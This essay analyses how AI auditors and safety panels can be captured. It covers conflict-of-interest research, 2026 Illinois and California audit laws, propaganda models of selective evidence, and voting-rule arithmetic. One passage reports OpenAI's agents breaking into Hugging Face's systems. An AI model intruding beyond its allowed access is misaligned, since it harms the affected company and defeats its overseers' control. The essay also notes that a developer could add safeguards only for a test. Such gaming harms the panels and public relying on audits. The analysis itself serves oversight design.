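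Credit ratings offer a test of whether ratings depend on who pays for them. In the early 1970s Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until it switched to charging issuers in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of 797 corporate bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* Before the switch, Moody's rated the same bonds higher on average. The difference disappeared afterwards because Standard & Poor's ratings rose. They rose mainly for bonds with larger expected fees or weaker credit, which a general change in rating methods would not easily explain.

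### Declaring the conflict instead

Taking the choice of auditor away from companies is politically difficult. An easier remedy is to keep the payment but make the expert disclose it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this. Students guessed the value of jars of coins they saw only briefly and from a distance, and earned more for accurate guesses. Other students acted as advisers, examining the jars closely and suggesting a value. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was high.

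Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Advisers paid for high guesses suggested about $20 when their conflict of interest was secret and about $24 when the guessers knew of it. The guessers discounted the advice, but not enough. Their guesses averaged about $17 when the conflict was secret and $18 when it was disclosed, so disclosure helped the advisers.

Cain and his co-authors offer two explanations. An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice may exaggerate to compensate. An adviser may also feel that biased advice is acceptable once the listener has been warned, which psychologists call moral licensing. A panel member who declares consulting income from a developer and then argues for the developer's model could be doing either without intending to deceive.

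In later experiments, disclosure did not always backfire. Ismayilov and Potters (2013) found that disclosing an adviser's interests neither hurt nor helped. Church and Kuang (2009) found that disclosure reduced bias when investors could pay to punish their advisers. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to take on a conflict of interest, and more of them avoided it if they would have to disclose it.

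The students in the coin-jar experiment had no reputation to protect and little to fear from a disappointed guesser, so the original result probably overstates the danger for a professional who expects to work again. Even so, a declaration of interests seems to help most when someone can act on it. A panel that asks for declarations before it appoints members, and turns some candidates away on the basis of them, should benefit more than one that only reads them out before a vote.

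### The audit laws of 2026

American states have started to write rules for AI auditors, and the one state with a mandatory audit, Illinois, has a system that resembles Gujarat's old one. Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that large developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, must retain an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The New York legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped from the bill after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

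Under the Illinois law, each developer publishes its own framework for managing catastrophic risks, and an auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law's rules on frameworks. The auditor must describe any lack of compliance (DLA Piper, 2026). The audit will not produce a safety verdict, so a developer that faithfully followed a weak framework might still get a good report.

Wilson Sonsini writes that developers must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents they have published. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that the developer has to publish only a "high-level summary", within 30 days of receiving the report. It also says that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. That would stop an auditor from owning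 shares in its client, but the auditor would still want the client to hire it again next year, the same incentive that Gujarat's auditors had.

The companies under audit had some influence on these rules, including those on who may audit them. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments on auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of proprietary information addressed concerns from Anthropic, among others. There is nothing sinister in asking for clarification, since an unclear audit law helps nobody.

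California approved two laws on 9 September 2026. One of them, AB 1405 (text in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026), covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. From 2029, only auditors on a public register may sell these audits. They may not audit their own work or have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, but reasonable pay for the audit does not count as such an interest. Their report goes to the audited company and must disclose any important gaps in what they could see. The law does not require anyone to publish the report.

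An earlier draft of AB 1405 would have banned auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final text bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could apply to the developer as soon as that work ends. In a field with few experts, many of them employed by developers, the prospect of a job could influence an auditor more than the fee does.

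The other law, SB 813, directs a state agency to create a process by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risks. Developers do not have to hire one. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets these auditors accept market-rate payment from the company they assess, provided that the payment does not depend on the result. That bars a company from paying more for a good report, but an auditor on a fixed fee can still lose a client by giving it a bad one. Designated auditors must report changes in their funding each year, and the agency will be able to suspend or end their designation.

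The designation would have been worth more to developers under an early draft. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that courts would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless an injured person rebutted the presumption. That would have encouraged developers to get certified, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. Under the final law, a court may treat an audit that followed a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive. Developers now have less reason to look for a lenient auditor, but also less reason to hire any auditor.

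| | Gujarat experiment | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Researchers, by lot | Developer | Left open, but the auditor must be on the register | Developer, if it wants an audit |
| Who pays | Central fund | Developer, as the hiring party | Left open; reasonable pay allowed | Developer may pay market rates |
| Who can remove the auditor | Not the factory | Developer can presumably switch each year | State can strike it off; contract terms left open | State can end its designation; contract terms left open |
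| What the auditor may see | Pollution at the factory | All reasonably necessary material, unredacted | Left open; report must list gaps | Left open |
| Who sees the findings | Factory and regulator | Public gets a high-level summary | Audited company | Left open; yearly report covers methods and funding |
| Who re-checks the work | Colleges repeat 20 percent of readings | No routine re-check reported; attorney general enforces the law | Agency may investigate complaints | No routine re-check |

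### Voluntary promises and embedded evaluators

Companies have also promised audits that no law requires. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord has no legal force, so a troublesome auditor could not use it to contest a dismissal, though the company might suffer bad publicity.

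Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed his company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside it. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match the commitment. Embedded evaluators could see things that never reach a written report, which would help because developers hold most of the evidence. But working so closely with a developer could also affect their judgement. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. If the company also chooses the evaluators and renews their contracts, the evaluators would face the same pressure as Gujarat's auditors did under the old system.

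Auditors can be paid in forms other than cash. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated. METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on Senator Jerry McNerney's website. The investigators also used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. The case shows that even an investigator who takes no fee may depend on the developer for expensive help that the developer can refuse next time, though it does not show that METR softened its findings.

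### Borrowing the Gujarat design

A state could adopt much of the Gujarat design without creating new institutions. Illinois already plans to charge large developers a proportional fee to cover the cost of administering its law. The state could add the cost of audits to that fee, draw each developer's auditor by lot from a register like California's, and pay a second team to repeat part of the work.

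Random assignment would have fewer auditors to draw from in AI. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 firms were auditing several hundred factories. Far fewer organisations can examine a frontier model, and there are only a handful of large developers. Some auditors would also have to withdraw because they had worked for the developer or a rival. Auditors need time to learn how a developer works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for complex audits. With longer assignments, new auditors would have to learn this less often, but the auditor and the developer would have more time to become friendly.

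The Gujarat experiment also provides no evidence about blockers, because every factory wanted a low reading. A hostile agency, or a rival company with influence over it, might prefer an auditor who finds fault with everything. Assigning auditors by lot would prevent the agency from picking one for a particular case, but the agency could still decide who gets onto the register. The second team would therefore have to look for exaggerated dangers as carefully as for missed ones.

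### When there is nothing to measure again

The colleges in Gujarat could catch a false reading by taking the same reading again. Parts of an AI audit can also be repeated. If the developer keeps an exact copy of the model, a second team can rerun a test, count how often the model helps with a forbidden request, and compare the count with the first auditor's. The second team can also check whether the developer followed its own framework. Both teams would need to examine the version that customers will use, because a developer could add safeguards for the test and remove them later. Gujarat's factories could similarly switch on their cleaning equipment for the day, since they knew when the auditor was coming.

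But someone also has to judge whether the tests covered the right dangers, and whether a model that behaved well in them will behave well in untested situations. No instrument gives the true answer to either question. A second team can only offer another opinion, and it may make the same mistakes as the first.

This makes the accuracy bonus risky to copy. In Gujarat it rewarded auditors for matching a measurement. If it rewarded AI auditors for matching another team's opinion, they could most safely earn it by predicting what most experts would say and repeating it. An auditor who reported a danger that the others had missed would lose money, and the regulator would be paying for a manufactured consensus even if no developer bribed anyone.

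Regulators could pay the bonus only for results that a second team can reproduce, or only for audits of test models with planted flaws, where researchers know the right verdict. But researchers can only plant flaws they have thought of, so an auditor with a perfect score on these tests might still miss a new one.

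## Models of how selected evidence misleads honest judges

Repeating a measurement can expose a false result, but it can't reveal that someone picked a true result from a larger set because it suited them. The tobacco papers can't show how much damage this selection does, so philosophers and economists have built models in which they can add or remove a propagandist to see how this affects people who reason carefully from everything they hear.

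### Scientists, policymakers and a propagandist

Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, adapted a model that the economists Bala and Goyal had devised to study how people learn from their neighbours. Scientists choose between two options, such as an old treatment and a new one. Option A is familiar and succeeds half the time. Option B is new, and the scientists know only that it succeeds either slightly more or slightly less often than A. In the simulations B is always the better option, and each run goes as follows:

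1. Each scientist starts with a random credence in B, a number between 0 and 1 for how probable she thinks it is that B is better.
2. In each round, scientists with a credence above 0.5 try B a fixed number of times. The others use A and learn nothing new about B.
3. Scientists share their results with the colleagues they are linked to, either two neighbours in a ring or everyone. They then update by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.
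4. The run ends when all the scientists have given up on B or all are more than 99 percent sure of it.

Policymakers run no tests. They start out sceptical, with credences between 0 and 0.5. Each listens to a fixed number of scientists and to a propagandist, who sees every scientist's results and wants the policymakers to prefer A. They apply Bayes' rule to every result they hear but make no allowance for the propagandist's motive.

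### A worked example

Suppose option B succeeds with probability 0.55 or 0.45, and the true value is 0.55. Each study has 10 trials. A judge starts with a credence of 0.4 that B is the better option, so her odds are 0.4 to 0.6, or 0.67.

A success is about 1.22 times (0.55/0.45) as likely if the true rate is 0.55 as it is if the rate is 0.45. Each success therefore multiplies her odds by this factor and each failure divides them by it, so only the difference between the number of successes and failures matters. Twenty typical studies contain 110 successes and 90 failures, a difference of 20. The unrounded factor, 11/9, raised to the 20th power is about 55. This raises her odds to about 37, which is a credence of 37/38, or 0.97.

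But honest studies vary, and about 26 percent will have four successes or fewer, so twenty studies should include about five that make B look worse than A. Suppose a propagandist passes on only five such studies, with four successes each. The judge sees 20 successes and 30 failures. The ten extra failures each divide her odds by 1.22, which brings them down to 0.09 and her credence to 0.08.

| What the judge hears | Successes minus failures | Odds multiplied by | Final credence in B |
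|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Twenty typical studies | +20 | 55 | 0.97 |
| Only five unfavourable studies | −10 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| All twenty, then the five again | +10 | 7.4 | 0.83 |

Nobody has falsified anything, and the judge's arithmetic is correct. The example slightly understates how far she would be misled, because studies with four successes or fewer average only about 3.5.

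### Selective sharing

Weatherall and colleagues first simulated a propagandist who could pass on only the scientists' own results, and who in each round chose those that favoured A. They tried communities of 4 to 50 scientists, studies of 1 to 1,000 trials, and success rates for B from 0.51 to 0.7. Policymakers listened to anywhere from one scientist to all of them. The reported results are averages over 1,000 runs.

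Without a propagandist, policymakers' beliefs lagged only slightly behind the scientists'. With one, policymakers in many simulated communities became nearly certain that A was better, while the scientists correctly settled on B. Listening to more scientists protected policymakers, because each scientist supplied results the propagandist had not picked.

Larger studies also helped. When B succeeds 55 percent of the time, a study of 100 trials still has about a 13 percent chance of favouring A, but with 1,000 trials the chance is below one in a thousand, so the propagandist has almost nothing to pass on. A larger difference between the options also helps. If B succeeded 70 percent of the time, only about 5 percent of ten-trial studies would favour A. But when B's advantage was very small, about a tenth of a percentage point, studies favouring A became more common as studies grew, at every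 size the researchers examined.

Adding scientists did not reliably help policymakers. If each policymaker can follow only a few scientists, a bigger community mainly gives the propagandist more misleading results to choose from. Spending a fixed research budget on a few large studies worked better than spreading it across many small ones. AI evaluators who each run a small test of the same model may therefore give a promoter or a blocker more results to select from, unless someone pools the results before anyone can quote them separately.

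Slow agreement among scientists could help or harm a policymaker. Weatherall and colleagues describe a tug of war in which, on average, the scientists' results raise the policymaker's credence in B each round and the propagandist's selection lowers it. More rounds bring the policymaker closer to the truth if the scientists have the larger effect, and further from it if the propagandist does. Policymakers did better with slow agreement when studies had 20 trials and a success rate of 0.7, but with quick agreement when studies had 5 trials and a rate of 0.55. The philosopher Kevin Zollman had earlier found that slow agreement often protects scientists from settling on a mistake. The leaded petrol committee of 1925 had too little time for the harm to appear, but waiting could also mislead a panel that faces small, noisy studies.

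### Biased production

In the second set of simulations, the propagandist ran its own studies of B and published only those that favoured A. Its studies used the same methods as the scientists' and drew on the same true success rate. The propagandist's budget ranged from one scientist's to the whole community's, and communities had 4 to 20 scientists.

Adding scientists now always helped the policymakers, because the propagandist could no longer use independent researchers' results. A richer propagandist did more damage. For any budget, its best strategy was to split its trials into the smallest possible studies. Suppose it can afford 50 trials of an option that succeeds 55 percent of the time. If it runs a single study of 50 trials, it has about one chance in five of getting a result it wants to publish. If it runs 50 studies of one trial each, it can expect about 22 failures. If it publishes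 only those, the judge in the worked example ends up with a credence below 0.01.

Weatherall and colleagues conclude that selective sharing is often the propagandist's better strategy, at least when the community is large and the question is hard. It costs less, and nobody can dismiss the results on the grounds that the propagandist funded them. This ranking depends on research being expensive. An AI developer can repeat a test of its own model many times at little cost, so biased production may suit the developer better than it suited a cigarette company.

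An honest person can also distort the sample. In a further variant, the policymakers got all their information from a journalist who tried to be fair by passing on one result for each side in every round. This never made their beliefs more accurate than passing on two random results or all of them, and it often made them much less accurate. Because the results favouring B were stronger on average, the policymakers still moved toward the truth, but more slowly. A panel chair who let promoters and objectors present the same number of studies would distort the evidence in the same way.

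### A company that never changes its mind

In these simulations the propagandist misleads only the policymakers. *The Problem of Intransigently Biased Agents* (Holman and Bruner, 2015) had already studied a company that misleads the researchers themselves. Its historical example is DES, a synthetic oestrogen that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage. By 1954 four randomised trials with more than 2,000 women had failed to show that it worked, but the manufacturers kept promoting it whatever the evidence, and doctors wrote about 100,000 prescriptions a year throughout the 1960s.

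In the model, doctors choose between a drug that works 51 percent of the time and a company's drug that works 50 percent of the time. The company tests only its own drug, reports results that are a few percentage points too good and, unlike the doctors, never changes its mind. The doctors treat its results like any colleague's.

Even if all the doctors start with the right belief, they can't keep it. Once they all use the better drug, only the company produces new data on the other one, and eventually its reports lead a doctor to switch. Her own honest results then help correct the error, she and her neighbours switch back, and the cycle starts again. Six doctors in a sparsely connected network used the better drug 42 percent of the time in the last 1,000 of 2,000 rounds. When all six were linked to each other, they used it 63 percent of the time, because fewer of them had to repeat the debunking.

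Holman and Bruner then let doctors adjust how much they trusted each source. Each doctor compared the results she received with what she already believed, and gave the source more weight if they were statistically compatible and less if they were not. With a company bias of eight percentage points, doctors in the fixed network almost never prescribed the better drug, but doctors who could adjust their trust prescribed it 80 percent of the time. A larger bias was easier to detect, so the company did best with a subtle one.

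Some doctors kept trusting the company because it had shaped the beliefs they used to judge it. Judging sources by existing beliefs would also make a safety panel discount an honest researcher who reported an unexpected danger. Weatherall and colleagues mention related work in which apparently reasonable rules for discounting unreliable sources led to lasting polarisation. Britain's drug advisory agency, NICE, considered giving less weight to industry-funded studies but decided against it. Where later, larger studies exist, a panel would be safer judging a source by how well its past results matched them.

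### Industrial selection

Holman and Bruner argue in *Experimentation by industrial selection* (2017) that a company can bias a research community without corrupting any individual, by choosing which researchers to fund. Their argument requires that researchers use different methods, some of which tend to favour the company, and that the profession reward productivity.

Researchers whose methods suit a company can use its money to run larger studies, publish more and train more students, who then use the same methods in their own laboratories. Weatherall and colleagues give the example of drugs meant to prevent heart failure. Industry funded studies that measured whether the drugs reduced irregular heartbeats, and these studies found that the drugs worked very well. The researchers who ran them could have believed in their method throughout. Later studies, which industry did not fund, counted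 deaths and found that the drugs substantially increased them.

*The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (O'Connor, 2019) explains how such selection can work among laboratories, though its model is about risky research and doesn't include a company. In the model, old laboratories close, the most successful laboratories place their students in new ones, and the students inherit some of their teachers' practices. Risky research became less common in the simulations when students could not repeat their teachers' success. By the same logic, a company would gain most by funding a method that is easy to teach.

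Holman and Bruner doubt that independent funding is as good a remedy for industrial selection as it seems. For example, an independent funder who rewards past publications would probably favour the laboratories that a company had already built up.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues see a similar pattern in research on social media. Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or assisted studies of labels and prompts that discourage users from sharing false stories. Such studies may be sound and useful, but they draw attention to users' behaviour and away from platform design. They could also influence independent researchers, who often copy the methods of earlier studies.

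Selective sharing becomes easier after industrial selection, because the literature contains more favourable results to choose from. Consulting more scientists would protect a panel less than the simulations suggest if the company had funded many of those scientists.

### How much doubt a company would buy

None of these models explains how much a company would spend. In *Manufacturing doubt* (Bramoullé and Orset, 2018), scientists estimate the probability that an industry's pollution is harmful, and the industry can pay for reports suggesting that it is not. Citizens mistake each report for an independent experiment. The government, which Bramoullé and Orset call populist, then chooses the policy that seems best given the citizens' beliefs.

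Each report divides the public's odds of harm by the same factor, much as a failure did in the worked example. Bramoullé and Orset's 2015 working paper includes a numerical case in which an experiment points the right way about 65 percent of the time, so the factor is about 1.8. The industry's behaviour falls into three ranges:

- While scientists put the probability of harm below 0.3, the industry buys nothing, because regulation is too mild a threat.
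- Between 0.3 and 0.97, it buys just enough reports to hold public belief at 0.3. That takes about five reports when scientists are at 0.9 and about seven when they are near 0.97.
- Above 0.97, it stops at once, and public belief jumps to match the scientists'.

The spending stops abruptly because a few reports hardly affect someone who is nearly certain. The industry would have to buy many reports before the public began to waver, and at some point the cost exceeds the benefit. Spending on doubt therefore peaks just before scientists become convinced. A safety panel that judged how unsettled the science was by counting contrary reports would be most misled when the question was nearly settled.

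The industry's spending also depends on prices and profits, since it aims for a lower level of public concern when reports are cheaper or its activity is more profitable. More precise science makes scientists converge on the truth faster, but it also makes each of the industry's reports more persuasive, because citizens can't tell them from real experiments. In the simulations of Weatherall and colleagues, better studies instead weakened the propagandist, because that propagandist had to find real results, whereas this industry can buy a favourable report whatever the truth. A panel should therefore check that it can trace every report to a real study before it relies on better science for protection.

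Bramoullé and Orset identify a condition under which an emissions tax leads the industry to spend more on miscommunication than a direct limit on emissions would. A populist government may also fund too little research, or just enough to help the industry reassure people, because its measure of success improves when citizens worry less.

An independent research agency always reduces the losses in this model. When scientists initially put the probability of harm at 0.9, society achieved about 10 percent of the best attainable welfare if the populist government controlled research funding, and about 53 percent if an independent agency did. The agency funded far more research than would otherwise have been worthwhile when scientists already suspected harm, to push their beliefs beyond the range in which the industry buys doubt. It funded almost none when their initial suspicion was lower, since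 a little research could leave their beliefs inside that range. The result suggests that a small, inconclusive research programme may help whoever profits from doubt, though it would be rash to stop AI safety research on this basis.

### The same method in a blocker's hands

The mathematics of selective sharing is the same whether the propagandist wants a product sold or stopped. In the worked example, suppose option B is the release of a new AI system and a rate of 0.55 means that the system is safe. The judge would approve the release if she saw all the evidence, but she refuses when a propagandist who wants to block it shows her only the five most alarming studies, all of them genuine.

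If the true rate is instead 0.45, the system is dangerous. Twenty typical studies would lower the judge's credence that it is safe from 0.4 to about 0.01. A promoter who showed her only five studies, each with six successes, would raise that credence to 0.83. Favorable studies, with six successes or more, are exactly as common for the dangerous system as alarming ones were for the safe system.

The rule for release can still make one side's task easier. Suppose the judge may clear a system only if she is at least 95 percent sure it is safe. Twenty typical studies of a safe system make her 97 percent sure, but if a blocker gets her to count two of the alarming ones twice, she drops to 94 percent. To bring her to 95 percent on a dangerous system, a promoter would have to show her nine studies with six successes each and keep all other evidence from her.

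Bramoullé and Orset model only an industry lobby, but they expect that competition with an environmental lobby would probably raise the industry's spending and might make it give up sooner. They also cite a European Environment Agency review that found far fewer false alarms than early warnings that governments ignored. The review probably undercounts false alarms, because false refusals are hard to detect.

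### How far to trust the models

The agents are much simpler than real panels. They consider only two possible success rates, so they never face a danger that nobody had thought of, and every study is equally relevant. Policymakers start out favoring the propagandist's position. The results also depend on the settings, and a propagandist who dominates when studies are small and differences are slight can be harmless when both are large. Weatherall and colleagues claim that the process could plausibly occur in the real world, and they use the historical record to argue that it mattered for tobacco.

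Some of the propagandist's power comes from double counting, since a policymaker may hear the same result from both the scientist who produced it and the propagandist. This double counting is realistic, because people do give more weight to a finding they hear repeatedly. When the researchers removed it, the results were similar but the propagandist was weaker, especially against policymakers who listened to many scientists. A panel could easily reduce a propagandist's influence in the same way by giving every study an identifying number and counting it once.

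Weatherall and colleagues also left out the runs in which the scientists themselves settled on the wrong answer, up to a tenth of the total. Their results therefore show how a propagandist can mislead policymakers even when the scientists are right. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) reports 2,301 simulations with no propagandist, in which scientists built theories from their own data and borrowed from colleagues. The scientists consistently overrated their theories, and favouring the colleagues who seemed most successful made this worse. The simulations don't test the propaganda model, but they suggest that hearing from more scientists is less useful when all of them have copied the same theory.

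The most doubtful assumption is that judges ignore the propagandist's motive, and other economists have dropped it. *Merchants of Doubt* (2016), a working paper on corporate influence, uses a signalling model, in which listeners take the speaker's motive into account. In this model, the firm profits by creating doubt about the credibility of the groups that bring scientific findings to policymakers.

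A judge who allowed for the selection could do far better. Suppose the judge in the earlier example, who saw only five studies with four successes each, knows that twenty studies took place and that the propagandist would have shown her every unfavourable one. She can infer that the other fifteen each had at least five successes. A study has a probability of about 0.74 of producing at least five successes if B is the better option and 0.50 if it is not, so each unseen study multiplies her odds by about 1.49. Together the fifteen raise her credence from 0.08 to 0.97, the same as if she had read all twenty.

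She needs only the correct number of studies to do this, and a public register of evaluations could supply it. But if a developer or a campaign group ran another forty tests without reporting them, she would draw a confident conclusion from the wrong total.

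## How many votes it takes to capture a panel under each rule

The judge in those models was one person. A panel combines the judgements of many people, so an interested party has to influence enough members to change the result. The voting rule determines how many that is.

Suppose a panel has n members and clearance needs k votes. A promoter who controls k members gets clearance however the others vote. A blocker must leave fewer than k votes for clearance, which takes control of n − k + 1 members. These two numbers add up to n + 1 whatever k is, or 16 for a panel of 15. Raising k by one means the promoter needs one more member and the blocker needs one fewer, so no choice of k makes both tasks harder.

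| Votes needed to clear, out of 15 | Votes a promoter must control | Votes a blocker must control |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (simple majority) | 8 | 8 |
| 10 (two thirds) | 10 | 6 |
| 12 (four fifths) | 12 | 4 |
| 15 (unanimity) | 15 | 1 |

### The default decides whom a veto helps

The table assumes that a system stays off the market unless enough members vote to release it. If the system is already in use and the panel votes on whether to restrict it, the number of votes each side needs is swapped. Under a ten-vote rule, the promoter can then block the restriction with six votes, and a party that wants the system withdrawn needs ten. A veto rule lets a single member block a restriction as well as a release. Under the Rotterdam Convention on trade in hazardous chemicals, for example, one government's objection can keep a substance off the treaty's list.

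A developer therefore needs ten votes to get its system cleared but only six to keep it on sale. If clearance lapsed after a year, the developer would need ten votes again, but blockers would also get a new chance every year to stop a system that people had come to rely on.

Whoever drafts the motion can sometimes choose the default. Suppose nine members favour release and six oppose it. A motion to approve the release fails because it needs ten votes, and a motion to object to the release fails for the same reason. The members' opinions are the same in both cases, but the first wording keeps the system off the market and the second lets it through.

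### Adding honest mistakes

A promoter rarely needs to control enough votes to guarantee clearance, because some honest members will mistakenly vote its way. Suppose, for illustration, that each honest expert has a 30 percent chance of wrongly voting to clear a dangerous system, and that the experts' mistakes are independent. If clearance needs 10 of 15 votes, a panel with no captured members clears a dangerous system about 0.4 percent of the time. If the promoter controls three members, only seven of the other 12 need to err, and the false clearance rate rises to 3.9 percent. With six members captured, the rate rises to about 27 percent, although the promoter is still four votes short of the 10 it needs.

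Honest experts who fail to recognise a safe system help blockers in the same way. Under the ten-vote rule, an uncaptured panel clears a safe system about 94 percent of the time, and three captured blockers reduce that to 56 percent.

| Votes needed | Chance of clearing a dangerous system, no capture | Same, with 3 captured promoters | Chance of clearing a safe system, no capture | Same, with 3 captured blockers |
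|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.0% | 28% | 99.6% | 93% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 3.9% | 94% | 56% |
| 12 | 0.01% | 0.2% | 65% | 7% |
| 15 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 3.5% | 0% |

Requiring a unanimous vote almost eliminates false clearance here, but it would also lead an uncaptured panel to refuse more than 96 percent of safe systems. Developers would soon stop applying, or lobby to abolish the panel.

Choosing between the middle rows requires a judgement about how bad each error is. If safe and dangerous systems are equally common and nobody has captured any panel members, requiring 12 votes instead of 10 causes about 80 extra false refusals for each false clearance it prevents. Someone who expects a false clearance to lead to a few lawsuits would keep the 10-vote rule. Someone who thinks it could kill millions of people would readily accept the extra refusals, and might be right to. But they should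 also plan for blockers, who need only four votes under the 12-vote rule.

### Misleading everyone at once

A promoter can do more by misleading the whole panel than by buying a few of its members. Suppose the developer leaves its worst test results out of the file, and each expert's chance of wrongly clearing the system rises from 30 to 60 percent. The chance of false clearance under the ten-vote rule then rises from 0.4 to about 40 percent. The promoter would have to capture six or seven of the 15 members to get the same result. A recusal rule would not detect the missing results, because every member could be free of conflicts of interest.

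The usual argument for panels relies on the Condorcet jury theorem, which applies to groups that decide by majority vote and whose members make independent errors. If each member is more likely to be right than wrong, the group's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. The argument's main weakness is that if each member is more likely to be wrong, a larger group becomes almost certain to be wrong.

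Members who read the same file do not make independent errors. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the evidence is misleading, and that each expert errs 60 percent of the time if it is and 30 percent of the time if it isn't. Under majority rule, a panel of 15 would then wrongly clear a dangerous system about 12 percent of the time. A panel of 101 would still do so about 10 percent of the time, and adding more members would not help, because a large panel is almost always wrong when the evidence is misleading. With a two-thirds rule, a large panel could withstand an individual error rate of 60 percent but not 70 percent. Paying for a second, independent set of tests would usually protect such a panel better than paying for more seats.

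### Changing who votes

An interested party can also change a panel's membership without changing any member's opinion. Suppose eight of 15 members favour clearance and the rule requires two thirds of the members. The promoter can reach that threshold by adding six supporters (14 of 21), removing three opponents (8 of 12), or replacing two opponents with supporters (10 of 15).

If the rule requires a fixed number of votes, such as ten, removing opponents does not help the promoter, who still has only eight supporters. But a fixed number makes packing easier, since two more friendly seats are enough. A blocker facing a panel with 12 of 15 members in favour gains nothing by adding opponents under this rule, but needs to remove only three supporters, compared with seven under a two-thirds share.

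| Change to the roster | Changes needed if the rule is two thirds of members | Changes needed if the rule is ten votes |
|---|---|---|
| Promoter with 8 of 15 adds friends | 6 | 2 |
| Promoter with 8 of 15 removes opponents | 3 | Cannot succeed |
| Promoter with 8 of 15 replaces opponents with friends | 2 | 2 |
| Blocker facing 12 of 15 adds opponents | 4 | Cannot succeed |
| Blocker facing 12 of 15 removes supporters | 7 | 3 |
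| Blocker facing 12 of 15 replaces supporters with opponents | 3 | 3 |

A panel could require both ten votes and two thirds of its members. The promoter would then have to add six friends and could not win by removing anyone, but the blocker could either add or remove members, whichever was easier. None of these rules protects against replacing members, so the panel also needs fixed terms and an appointing body that neither side controls. If a two-thirds rule counts only votes cast, every recusal and abstention works like a removal. A promoter could then get three opponents disqualified for old consulting fees and win 8 to 4.

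Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1987), in *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?*, studied whether an election's chairman can easily work out which voters to add or delete to make his favourite option win. They assumed that the chairman knows everyone's preferences and that everyone votes sincerely. Under plurality voting, where the option with the most first choices wins, the task is easy. The chairman counts how many more votes his favourite needs and looks for that many supporters among the possible new voters. Under Condorcet voting, where an option must beat every other option head to head, the task can require an impractical amount of computation in large elections, because each new voter affects several contests at once.

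This protection disappears when the only options are "safe" and "not safe", because both methods reduce to a majority vote. Even with more options, it would be weak on a small panel. A panel of 15 has only 32,768 possible combinations of members to remove, which a computer could check almost instantly. Bartholdi and colleagues caution that their measure of difficulty concerns the worst cases in large elections.

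With three options, a chairman may be able to decide the result by choosing the order of votes, without changing the membership. Suppose five members rank full release first, restricted release second and refusal last. Another five prefer restricted release, then refusal, then full release. The last five prefer refusal, then full release, then restricted release, perhaps because they think restrictions create false confidence. In pairwise votes, full release beats restricted release by 10 to 5, restricted release beats refusal by 10 to 5, and refusal beats full release by 10 to 5. If the panel first compares restricted release with refusal and then compares the winner with full release, full release wins. A chairman who wants a refusal would have the panel compare the two kinds of release first, then compare the winner with refusal. Publishing the order of votes before anyone knows the members'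 views would remove this power.

### Staying away

A quorum is the minimum number of members who must be present for a valid vote. If a panel of 15 has a quorum of q, then 16 − q absent members can prevent any decision. With a quorum of ten, a blocker needs six members to stay away, compared with the eight votes needed to defeat clearance under simple majority. If three seats are vacant and the quorum is still ten, only three more members have to be absent. An official who controls appointments can block decisions alone by leaving enough seats unfilled. A panel can also lose its quorum through suspensions, as the US vaccine committee did when a court suspended 13 of its 15 members.

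Lowering the quorum helps promoters instead. If eight members can hold a valid meeting and two thirds of those present can clear a system, six votes are enough when seven members are away. A panel could avoid both problems by letting absent members vote remotely and appointing substitutes in advance. Choosing the substitutes by lot is preferable, because otherwise whoever names them gains the same power as whoever names the members.

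### Why unanimity can weaken honest votes

A unanimity rule may not prevent false clearance, though most people would expect it to. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer 1998) makes the corresponding argument about criminal juries. A juror's vote matters only when it changes the verdict, and under unanimity that happens only if all the other jurors vote to convict. A juror with doubts may reason that if everyone else has seen signs of guilt, she is probably mistaken, so she votes to convict. But if the others reason the same way, their votes do not show that they saw signs of guilt. In the model, the chance of convicting an innocent defendant never falls to zero under unanimity, however large the jury.

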